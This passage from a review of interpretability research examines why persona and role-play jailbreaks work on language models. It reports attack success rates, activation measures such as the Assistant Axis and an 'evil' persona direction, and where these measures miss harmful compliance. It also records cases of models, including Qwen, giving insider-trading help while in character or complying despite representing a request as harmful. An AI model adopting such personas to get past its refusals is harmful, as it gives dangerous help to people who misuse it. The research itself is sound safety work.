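Deleting the persona from the full wrapper still leaves harmful compliance at 65.8%. This result fits the competing-objectives explanation better than the persona-selection explanation, unless the scenario alone implies a compliant character.

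### Applying the rates to current models

None of these rates was measured on a frontier model of 2026. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models in 2023, and the later studies used open-weight models that researchers could run themselves. Developers also update their models as attacks become known. Shah and colleagues note that the DAN jailbreak had already gone through 11 versions as developers patched it and users revised it.

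Commercial services can also add filters that check messages outside the model. Shah and colleagues did not use the optional filters, so their results describe the models without that protection. An attack that often succeeds on an unfiltered model could therefore succeed much less often on a finished product. But good results against other attacks would not show that a product resists role-play. On Claude 2, suffix attacks had a success rate of 2.1%, while persona attacks had one of 61.0%.

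### What the answers leave open

These experiments can't show whether the model's sense of identity has changed, because a harmful answer gets the same label either way.

Harmful compliance also depends on both willingness and ability. A small model may try to help with a harmful request but produce an answer too vague to count as harmful compliance. In the eight-way experiment, refusal rates were almost the same for the persona with the scenario (23.6%) and the scenario with the response instructions (23.7%), but harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first combination and 65.8% for the second. The response instructions may have made the answers more concrete without making the model more willing to help.

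Another problem is that each answer either counts as harmful compliance or doesn't, while the tendency to refuse may change gradually. Suppose each of a wrapper's three parts weakens refusal by one unit, and the model complies once refusal has weakened by two. Any one part alone would appear to do nothing, any two would succeed, and adding the third would make no difference, even though all three had the same effect inside the model. The results in the table roughly follow this pattern. The persona's 4 points could therefore come from a small internal change or from a large one that usually falls just short of changing the answer.

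## Measuring how far the model has moved from its default persona

Researchers who know which direction to measure in a model's activations can detect changes too small to alter its answer. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, one such direction, to measure how close a model is to its default persona while it writes an answer.

### Building the Assistant Axis

The method compares a model's activations when it behaves normally with its activations when it plays characters. Lu and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in five steps:

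1. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, both human and non-human, such as gamer, oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, telling the model to play it.
2. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The questions invite different answers from different characters. One asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
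3. GPT-4.1 mini sorted the answers into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. A role needed at least ten answers in one of the first two groups to stay in the data.
4. For each role, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the answers they kept. They did this separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could produce two vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.
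5. They collected another 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model as its normal self, with either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged those too.

They then ran principal component analysis on the role vectors. This technique finds the perpendicular directions, called components, along which a set of vectors varies most, and ranks them by how much variation each explains. In all three models, the first component had roles such as bard and ghost at one end and roles such as evaluator and analyst at the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from the analyst end of the range that the roles covered. It was less extreme on the next nine components, where it was 27% to 50% of the way in from the nearer end.

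The Assistant Axis itself is a simple difference in means. At a given layer, let $\bar{a}_{\text{default}}$ be the average activation for the normal answers, $\bar{a}_r$ the average for role $r$, and $R$ the set of roles that the model fully played:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar{a}_r$$

The measure is the projection of an activation $h$ onto $v$, $\langle h, v \rangle / \|v\|$. A higher value means the model is closer to its default Assistant persona.

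At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the axis and the first component is above 0.71 in each model, so at least half of the axis's squared length lies along that component. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means because the first component might represent something different in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default Assistant was not at either end of the first component.

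The axis is easy to reproduce. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. Which roles are sampled from the list therefore matters little, but the list itself could matter more. Every role has equal weight in the average, so a list with more criminals would give a different axis. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

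### How much of the activation the measurement covers

Just 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors. These small numbers don't show that personas are simple, because each role vector is an average over many answers, which removes most of the differences between individual answers. In 18,777 Assistant answers from a public collection of chats, Lu and colleagues found that the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Two answers can therefore have the same position on the Assistant Axis and still differ greatly in other ways.

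The axis may also partly reflect superficial features, such as whether an answer mentions that the model is an AI. The filter for full role-play removes answers with this disclaimer, while the normal answers can include it.

Lu and colleagues also ran answers written by Gemma's chat version through its base version, which had never been trained to play the Assistant, and repeated the analysis. The first component was almost the same (cosine similarity 0.93). They take this as a sign that the main differences between personas already exist after pre-training. But the base model was only processing text that another model had written, so the components may partly reflect what kind of speaker a text sounds like. A low projection is therefore good evidence that a model is writing in character, but weaker evidence that it represents itself as that character. Style can't be the whole explanation,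 though, because steering along the axis changes how readily models adopt roles.

### An attack followed turn by turn

Lu and colleagues tracked one persona jailbreak on Qwen 3 32B through a whole conversation. The first user message told the model to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading. The projections started far from the Assistant end, and Qwen gave unethical information when the user asked for it.

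The projection then depended on the kind of question. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a past, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough explanations, it returned to the Assistant's normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

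Qwen's projection was back in the normal range, which looks like a return to the default persona, but Qwen still complied half the time. The jailbreak message was still in the conversation and may have kept weakening refusal in a way the axis doesn't capture. The passport question also concerns a different crime from insider trading, so an insider-trading character may have had less reason to answer it. Asking the same question right after the jailbreak would show how much of the change came from the explanations.

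The axis may also be a poor measure of how harmful an answer is. If requests for practical instructions raise the projection, a character who calmly explains how to commit a crime may score as more like the Assistant than one who rants about it, even though the calm explanation is probably more useful to a criminal.

### What moves the projection between turns

Models also move away from the Assistant persona without a jailbreak attempt. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 playing the user. For each pairing of model and simulated user, they ran 100 conversations each on coding, writing, emotional problems, and the philosophy of AI. Models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations and mostly did in writing ones, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a specific creative voice. All three tested models drifted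 away in the emotional and philosophical conversations, so a low projection doesn't by itself indicate a jailbreak.

To find out what causes these shifts, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) and used linear regression to predict the projection of the model's next answer from these. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only about 10% of the variance in its change since the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

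The 10% may seem to suggest that messages have little power to move a model, but it is compatible with the opposite. Suppose that the latest message completely determines the position $p_t$ at turn $t$. Users tend to stay on a subject, so successive positions will be correlated. Call this correlation $c$. If the spread of positions stays constant, and the latest message contains no other information about the previous position, the share of the variance in $p_t - p_{t-1}$ that the message explains is

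$$\frac{(1-c)^2}{2(1-c)} = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 10%. Much of the change depends on the previous message, which the regression doesn't include.

The model's earlier position may still matter despite the 53% to 77% result, because the user's message can itself reflect earlier drift. A user whose chatbot has begun to sound mystical will probably write a different message from one whose chatbot is still fixing code. Lu and colleagues note that user messages depend on the conversation so far. A cleaner test would send an identical message after different conversations and compare the projections.

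In a persona-modulation jailbreak, a projection describes only one answer. The character may appear to fade while the user asks ordinary questions, then return when the user asks for something only the character would say.

### Does distance predict harmful answers?

A projection measured on a harmful answer can't show whether the persona came before the compliance, because both appear in the same text. The two-turn experiment with the angel and the demon avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues combined each of the 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 first turns, and recorded the projection of each first answer. They then followed every first turn with each of 440 harmful questions, making 1.21 million combinations.

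When a model's first answer was further from the Assistant persona, its second answer tended to be more harmful. The correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across the models, so the first-turn projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful-answer rates. The 2,750 points are not fully independent because they come from only 275 roles, but a correlation of this size is unlikely to be chance even with 275 points.

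The average relationship does not hold equally at both ends. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, explains in its summary that personas near the Assistant rarely complied with harmful requests, while only some of the distant ones did so at substantial rates. A high projection after the first turn was therefore fairly informative about the next answer, but a low one left open whether the character would comply.

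Persona selection would predict this result. But the experiment doesn't show that the change in position causes the harmful answers. The role prompt stays in the conversation during the second turn, so it could lower the first projection and weaken the later refusal through separate mechanisms.

### Distance and malice

Distance from the Assistant alone isn't enough to tell whether a persona is harmful. The prompt quoted in Anthropic's summary describes the angel as a guardian "embodying pure benevolence", yet the angel was about as far from the Assistant as the demon was.

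For example, suppose that each activation consists of two numbers, the second of which separates good from evil. The default Assistant is at (4, 0), the angel at (1, −2) and the demon at (1, 2). If these are the only two roles, their average is (1, 0), and the Assistant Axis is (4, 0) − (1, 0) = (3, 0). Both characters have a projection of 1 on this axis, compared with 4 for the Assistant, because the second number doesn't affect the projection. A polite fraudster at (3.5, 2) would have a projection of 3.5, close to the Assistant's, but be as malicious as the demon.

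Real activations probably don't separate these properties so neatly, but the results from Qwen suggest a similar pattern. Its third persona component, which is perpendicular to the first by construction, has caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe this as a range from empathetic to blunt. Robots are also at the blunt end, so the component doesn't measure criminality alone. Still, the first component, which is the main contrast between the Assistant and other characters, misses some of what distinguishes a smuggler from a healer.

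The traits most associated with the Assistant Axis in Qwen also describe manner more than morality. They range from transparent, grounded and flexible at the Assistant end to enigmatic, subversive and dramatic at the other. Poets and pirates are among the roles least similar to Qwen's default Assistant. A jailbreak that uses a theatrical villain could therefore lower the projection partly because the villain is theatrical.

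### A separate direction for "evil"

Measuring malice requires a direction that contrasts malicious characters with characters who are not malicious. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a way to do this for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Lu and colleagues describe the recipe, which they used for 240 traits of their own. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other suppressing it. The target model answers the same questions under both, and a judge scores from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer shows the trait. The trait direction is the average activation for answers that the first kind of prompt produced, minus the average for the second. For evil, the calculation is

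$$v_{\text{evil}} = \bar{a}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{a}_{\text{not evil}}$$

The default Assistant doesn't appear in this formula. A model can therefore move away from the Assistant without moving towards evil, or the reverse.

A higher projection on a trait direction doesn't guarantee that the model will behave differently. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) separately records the projection, a judge's rating of the trait in the answer, and the model's decision, such as how much money it shares. For jailbreaks, the equivalent decision is whether the model complies with a harmful request, and a sinister tone doesn't show that it has.

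*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an evil direction to study persona jailbreaks. Su, Zhou and colleagues built the direction with Chen and colleagues' procedure and averaged activations over the model's answers. Successful persona jailbreaks had much higher projections on this direction than direct harmful requests that failed.

This comparison has two serious limitations. The researchers used a version of Qwen 2.5 14B that they had further trained on answers from an evil character. The same kind of prompt almost never worked on the original model, so the result is weak evidence of how a persona attack moves an ordinary safety-trained model. The comparison is also between successful jailbreaks and failed ones. Malicious answers and refusals are very different texts, so averages over them would probably differ on an evil direction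 whatever caused the compliance. Comparing successful jailbreaks with harmless answers in the same character would help to separate the effect of the character from that of the harmful content. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

The label "evil" also covers several motives for harm. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts the answers used to build an evil direction into the psychologist Baumeister's four kinds: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Few of the answers showed a threatened ego or an ideal, so a direction built from them might miss some of the personas that attackers use. For example, Lu and colleagues tested a jailbreak with an eco-extremist who promotes violence for a cause and may have little in common with a sadist beyond a willingness to hurt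 people.

Some compliant characters may not be malicious. Su and colleagues also got harmful answers from models they had trained to be sycophantic, meaning excessively eager to please. In such a case, an evil projection could stay low while the model gave dangerous help.

### The same measurement in other languages

All the projections Lu and colleagues reported came from English prompts. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 30 other languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

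Random variation between samples explains little of the Swahili result. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, and two in English at 0.969. The usual correction for unreliable measurements divides the observed similarity by the square root of the product of these figures:

$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969}} \approx 0.41$$

This is still far below the similarity for Spanish. Translation quality could explain more of the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and questions and no human checked the translations.

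Ordinary answers in other languages also had lower projections on the English axis than ordinary English answers. The difference was generally larger for languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.831 between a language's share of web pages and its default projection. Yoo and colleagues suggest that models answering in these languages start closer to role-play, so a smaller shift could move them fully into it. This would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in these languages.

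Changing the language changes the activations in many ways, so a less worrying possibility is that some of that change happens to fall along the English axis without making the model any less like the Assistant. In either case, a fair measurement of a Swahili jailbreak has to use the model's normal Swahili answers as the baseline. With an English baseline, the model could appear to have left its default persona before the attack began.

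### Measurements on closed frontier models

Computing a projection requires access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models don't normally give outsiders. Lu and colleagues tested three open models, none of them frontier models. Two had no reasoning training, and the third, Qwen, was tested with reasoning switched off. No developer appears to have published Assistant Axis readings for a closed frontier model, though some may have taken them internally.

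Researchers can still look for persona drift in frontier models' answers. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 of these models from 10 organisations and appears to rely on their written output. It reports substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions, mainly in their tone and how they describe themselves. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, but they tested different models, in conversations of at most 15 turns. Without activations from the frontier models, it is hard to tell whether *ContextEcho* detected movement along something like the Assistant Axis or a change of style that would barely affect a model's position on it.

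*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the closest internal measurement on a closed model, GPT-4o. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. One of these, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. The jailbreak prompts that activated it most strongly were those that tried to change the model's understanding of the assistant character.

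This feature is closer to a measure of malice than to the Assistant Axis. It shows that some persona jailbreaks activate a representation of nasty characters in GPT-4o, a large commercial model, but it doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its default persona. The ranking also starts from the prompts that activated the feature most, so it doesn't show how many persona jailbreaks fail to activate it, as might happen when the persona is a polite professional.

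## Does role-play hide the harm or only stop the refusal?

Role-play might make a model represent a harmful request as acceptable (reframing), or the model might still represent it as harmful and answer anyway (recognition without refusal). Persona measurements can't distinguish these cases because they describe the character the model is playing, not how it represents the request. Distinguishing them requires measuring perceived harm and refusal separately.

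### Separating harm from refusal

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so any activation pattern that tracks refusal will seem to track harm as well. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues studied cases where Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen 2 Instruct 7B answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The mistaken refusals often happened because the request contained an alarming word, as when Llama 3 declined to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

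At each layer, the researchers used the probe described earlier to check whether the model's mistakes (harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused) resembled the average refused harmful request or the average answered harmless one. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. The answered harmful requests mostly resembled the other harmful ones, and the refused harmless requests mostly resembled the other harmless ones. At the last token before the answer, activations grouped mainly by whether the model refused, so the answered harmful requests resembled answered harmless ones and the refused harmless requests resembled refused harmful ones.

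However, the answered harmful requests were not all the same at the two positions. For the request position, the researchers could use requests that a model answered when they left out the template tokens after the request. For the assistant-start position, they had to add another benchmark, Sorry-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the other two benchmarks. Part of the reversal may therefore reflect this difference, but the refused harmless requests came from a single benchmark and also showed the reversal.

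The division also isn't complete, because the three models can often refuse without the closing template tokens. They still refused between 58.9% and 85.3% of harmful requests without those tokens, compared with 96% to 100% with them.

### The inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last request token:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{request}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{request}}$$

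For comparison, Zhao and colleagues computed a refusal direction at the assistant-start position from refused and accepted requests. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular.

Adding either direction to a harmless request could make a model refuse it. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. These refusals don't show what either direction represents, because the model might refuse either because the request now seems dangerous or because the words of a refusal have become more likely.

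The inversion test distinguishes these by giving the model a question for which "No" means that the request is harmless. After each request, the researchers asked whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. They then steered the model along each direction:

| Request | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
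|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it moves answers towards "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it moves answers towards "No" | Subtracting it mostly leaves "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's stated judgment of the request, even when this meant replacing a refusal-like word with an agreeable one. The refusal direction did not change that judgment, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it mainly carries surface signals of refusal.

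The evidence is better for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. If adding the refusal direction made a harmless request seem somewhat more dangerous, that would push the answer towards "Certainly". But adding it also makes the word "No" more likely, so the two effects could cancel. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as two arbitrary letters, would help rule this out.

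Treating harmfulness as a single direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harm in Qwen 2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction. A request may therefore score low on a general harmfulness direction because it involves an unusual kind of harm, not because the model represents it as harmless.

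### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

To apply this to jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues gave each prompt a harm score. At each of the $L$ layers, they compared the activation $h^l$ at the last request token with the harmful and harmless averages, then averaged the results:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

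A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful average. A refusal score was calculated the same way at the assistant-start position.

Optimised suffixes and prewritten templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. Some persuasion prompts lowered the harm score below zero too. Zhao and colleagues say only that these patterns hold "in some cases".

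They also used the harm score as a detector, Latent Guard, which shows how often the harm signal survived. All successful template jailbreaks had a positive harm score on both Llama models, but only 53.5% did on Qwen 2. The rate was 91% to 100% for suffixes and 41.6% to 75.0% for persuasion. The claim that templates leave the harm signal intact is therefore well supported for the two Llama models but doubtful for Qwen 2, where templates hid the harm more often than persuasion did.

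A score just below zero is weak evidence that a model represents a prompt as harmless. Zhao and colleagues note that zero may not be the right threshold, since the two groups of activations probably overlap. A long template may also add so much other text that the prompt's activations are not close to either average.

The persuasion result doesn't directly apply to role-play. Persuasion rewrites the request, so the new wording may justify a lower harm score, whereas a role-play wrapper can leave the request's wording unchanged. Templates are a closer comparison, but not all of them involve a persona.

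### Matched requests inside a role-play wrapper

Chowdhury and colleagues measured role-play itself, in a study from August 2026. Their score, introduced earlier, compares the harmful–benign contrast inside the wrapper, $\delta$, with the contrast without it, $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\|r\|^2}$$

They computed it at the request and at assistant start, using a separate $r$ for each position.

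As an invented example, let $r = (4, 0)$ at both positions. If the wrapped contrast is (3.1, 1) at the request, the score is (3.1 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.775. If it is (0.5, 0.9) at assistant start, the score is (0.5 × 4 + 0.9 × 0) / 16 = 0.125. Along the original direction, most of the harmful–benign contrast remains at the request, but little remains where the answer begins.

Chowdhury and colleagues considered only requests that the model refused without a wrapper. They separated those for which the wrapper removed the refusal from those for which the refusal survived. These are the results on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers and the available wrappers:

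| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

Every wrapper removed all of Qwen 3's refusals, so it has no results for surviving refusals. In the other three models, when refusal was lost, scores fell from 0.75–0.80 at the request to 0.09–0.14 at assistant start. When refusal survived, the assistant-start scores were 0.26–0.30. HarmBench results followed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. Chowdhury and colleagues call the drop between the two positions *safety-relay attenuation*.

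The request scores were nearly the same whether or not the model refused. If the wrappers worked by making requests look harmless, the score should have been lower for the requests on which they succeeded. For Gemma and Qwen 2.5, it was slightly higher. This comparison is better evidence against reframing than the high scores alone, because it relates the harm contrast to what the model did.

The assistant-start scores are also surprisingly low in cases where the model still refused. The contrast along its original direction had fallen to less than a third of its usual strength. The wrappers therefore seem to weaken the contrast even when they fail to stop the refusal, and refusal may depend on whether enough of the contrast remains. This would fit the possibility, raised by the answer-only experiments, that a persona can weaken refusal without changing the answer.

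### Whether the contrast fades or turns

The score is the product of how much of its length the contrast keeps and how closely it still points in its original direction:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|r\|} \times \cos(\delta, r)$$

In the invented example, the contrast at assistant start has a length of about 1.03, which is 26% of the original 4. Its cosine similarity to $r$ is about 0.49. Multiplying that percentage by the cosine similarity gives 0.125 again.

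The real results for Llama are similar. At assistant start, the contrast kept 29% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to the original. At the request, it kept 99% of its length and had a cosine similarity of 0.81. Chowdhury and colleagues could compare lost and surviving refusals in 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper. When refusal was lost, the contrast at assistant start kept less of its length in all 20 combinations, but its direction changed more in only 13. Loss of length therefore distinguishes lost refusals from surviving ones more consistently than change in direction does.

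Qwen 3 shows the opposite pattern when its step-by-step reasoning is switched on. On HarmBench, the contrast between harmful and benign requests at assistant start kept 46% of its length, but its cosine similarity to the original was only 0.08 and its score was close to zero. The model is about to write its reasoning at that point, so its answer may not yet be determined.

### How robust the measurements are

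The models rarely refused under some wrappers, so several comparisons rest on small groups. Under the academic wrapper, for example, Llama still refused only four of the relevant AdvBench requests, and Gemma and Qwen 2.5 refused none. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis after excluding wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals. They also replaced the references for lost and surviving refusals with a common one, estimated from other requests. The assistant-start score remained between 0.22 and 0.45 higher where the model still refused, and every confidence interval excluded zero.

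The missing system message is a weaker objection here than for the behavioural results, because Gemma had no system message in either condition and still showed the same pattern as the other models. The pattern also isn't limited to the four wrappers the researchers wrote, since they found something similar with automatically generated role-play prompts.

Errors in sorting the answers probably made the difference look smaller. If the search for set phrases missed a refusal given in character, that request was counted among the lost refusals, which made the two groups more alike.

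### What a high score at the request can show

The high request score does not by itself show that the model still represents the request as harmful, because the role-play wrapper leaves the request's words unchanged. Each harmful request is worded differently from its benign counterpart, and the activations at the request position are averaged over those words. Some of the contrast would therefore remain under a wrapper whether or not the model represented the request as harmful.

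As a baseline, researchers could apply the same wrappers to pairs of requests that differ in some harmless way, such as a request for a bread recipe and one for a soup recipe. If those pairs also scored about 0.8, the result would show that role-play preserves the content of a request in general, and would be weaker evidence that it preserves a judgment of harm.

The wrappers also place the response instructions after the request, so these instructions can't affect the request's score, even though they contributed most to harmful compliance in the eight-way experiment. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the result follows from the models' architecture, and they don't claim to have isolated a failure to pass information from one position to the other.

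The persona and most of the scenario come before the request, so they could have changed the score. The cosine similarities of about 0.8 suggest that they changed the contrast somewhat but did not remove it.

This problem affects Zhao and colleagues' measurements less because they were taken at the last token of the user's instruction. For a jailbreak, that appears to be the end of the whole prompt, including any text after the request. If so, the positive harm scores for templates on the Llama models mean that the harm signal persisted through the entire attack. That would be stronger evidence for recognition without refusal than a high score at the request alone. But Chowdhury and colleagues have the better-controlled comparison and the more relevant prompts, so neither study fully makes up for the other's weakness.

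### What a low score at assistant start can show

A drop in the contrast between harmful and benign requests at assistant start is roughly what we would expect from the model's answers. With the wrapper, the model is about to answer the harmful request instead of refusing it, and it answers the benign request either way. If activations at this position reflect the coming reply, the contrast should shrink regardless of why the model stopped refusing.

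The drop therefore doesn't explain why role-play works, but it does show where researchers can intervene. Chowdhury and colleagues restored many refusals by editing the activations there, which shows that these activations help produce the reply.

### The benign requests

Both scores depend on benign requests that the researchers wrote themselves, with no independent check. One of the benign counterparts to the AdvBench requests was still harmful, and another was malformed. A few mistakes among about 500 pairs should barely affect an average.

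A systematic difference between the harmful and benign requests would matter more. If the benign requests tended to be slightly more formal, that difference would be present with and without the wrapper, so it would raise the score at the request even though it is unrelated to harm. Matching the requests by topic and form makes large differences of this kind less likely.

### A readable signal may not be a used one

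Even if the contrast at the request does represent harm, the model may not use it during role-play. Zhao and colleagues showed that strengthening the harm signal made models refuse harmless requests, so the signal can influence refusal. But they showed this for requests without role-play, and the effect was weak in two of the three models. They suggest that models base refusal partly on the harm signal, but that it may not always be enough.

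The missing experiment is to strengthen the harm signal at a request inside a role-play wrapper. If refusal returned, the signal would still have some influence and might have been too weak. If nothing changed, the wrapper would probably be blocking the signal's effect at a later point. Chowdhury and colleagues edited activations only at assistant start, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

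The choice of wrappers also affects what the result means for persona attacks. The four wrappers present the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise (an authorised simulated attack) or historical case analysis. All four give a respectable reason for discussing harmful material, so reframing seems most likely with this kind of role-play. Even so, the harm contrast survived. An openly villainous character offers no such reason, and the contrast might survive at least as well there, but these wrappers don't test that.

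### Studies that found less perceived harm

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks work by distorting how the model represents harm. They studied seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. GPT-4 wrote a safe version of each harmful request from AdvBench, for example changing a question about stealing personal information into one about protecting it. The researchers trained probes to distinguish the harmful requests from the safe versions, then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts.

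In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe in roughly the first ten layers. They continued to classify prompts from DeepInception, which places a request inside several nested stories, as safe through the final layers. They did the same for two attacks that rewrite requests or turn them into coding tasks. But by the final layers, they classified prompts from PAIR, in which language models repeatedly revise an attack, as harmful.

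DeepInception is the most relevant of these to role-play, and at face value it supports reframing. But the probes may have measured refusal instead of harm. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three gave words such as "Sure" on the safe side and "cannot" on the harmful side. They took this as confirmation that the directions represent safety, but models also use these words to accept or refuse requests. They also read the last token of each prompt. If that token belongs to the template, Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal there.

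The early-layer results are even weaker. The probes approached 99% accuracy only after about the tenth layer, so they were less reliable in the early layers, where most attacks looked safe. The probes were also trained on plain requests, while a jailbreak can be a long piece of fiction or code. A probe with only two labels has to classify such a prompt as either safe or harmful, even if it resembles neither kind of request.

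For some PAIR prompts, by contrast, words of refusal remained likely up to the final layer, and no agreeable words appeared. If those attacks still succeeded, neither hidden harm nor a weak initial refusal signal explains them. He et al. suggest that a model may begin by refusing and then comply as it writes, which a measurement taken before the first word of the answer would miss.

The objection about position also applies to the reduced perception of harm reported in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024). Zhao and colleagues list that study among those that assumed the refusal direction encodes harmfulness. On their account, jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones at the final token because the model is about to accept both. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that perceived harm stayed the same. Measuring the same jailbreaks at both positions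 would give stronger evidence than reinterpreting the existing results.

Evidence for reframing also comes from a study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who altered a model's internal representation of its user and then had the model describe the motives behind a request. For some user identities, the model gave innocent motives for requests that would otherwise seem dangerous.

This method doesn't rely on whether the model is about to refuse, so the objection to He and colleagues doesn't apply. But the same changes to the activations also affected how the model described people when no dangerous request was involved, so they may have added a generally favourable tone to the descriptions as well as changing how the model interpreted the request. The evidence also comes mainly from Llama 2 13B Chat.

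The study concerns the user's identity, not the model's, but role-play can change both. A wrapper that casts the model as a security analyst implies that the user is a colleague or client. If that makes the request look more legitimate, reframing could contribute to the attack even though the wrapper describes only the model's role. An experimenter could test this by keeping the model's character the same while describing the user as either trustworthy or suspicious.

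### Reasoning that acknowledges the harm

Cases where a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse are easiest to see when the model writes down its reasoning, as in the examples mentioned earlier from Qin and colleagues' *Knowing-but-doing* (2026). In their title, they attribute these cases to moral disengagement, a psychological term for the ways people excuse conduct they know is wrong.

Such cases don't show how often role-play hides the harm, since a model could fail to mention a risk that its activations represent. A model might also write a standard warning because it has learned that warnings belong in discussions of dangerous subjects, and the warning might not affect its decision.

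Chowdhury and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen 3 did little to restore refusal. On AdvBench, the rate of harmful compliance under role-play was 97.4% with reasoning off and 91.6% with it on, and the model refused only 0.5% of requests with reasoning on. On HarmBench, harmful compliance was 88.9% with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. These figures don't show whether the reasoning mentioned the harm, but they make it unlikely that the attacks succeeded merely because the model answered without reasoning first.

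## Characters set by a prompt compared with characters set by training

A model that plays a criminal but still represents a request as harmful has kept at least one of its ordinary judgments. Sturgeon and colleagues tested how many other judgments a model keeps when it plays a historical character with outdated beliefs. They also trained characters into the models' weights. Persona jailbreaks normally use only a prompt, so comparing prompted and trained characters is relevant to how much such an attack is likely to change a model's judgments.

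### Reading belief from activations

The main experiment used ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Thucydides, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected, so a difference between the two sets should reflect the character's outlook.

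The researchers trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false factual statements, then applied them to the last token of each claim. To compare models, they rescaled the scores so that a model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. For a raw score $s$:

$$z = \frac{s - m_{\text{false}}}{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}$$

The *lift* is the change in $z$ after the model takes on a character. Suppose false statements average −2 and true ones average 2. If a claim moves from −1 to −0.6, its $z$ rises from 0.25 to 0.35, a lift of 0.10. A lift of 1 would move a typical false statement to the average for true ones.

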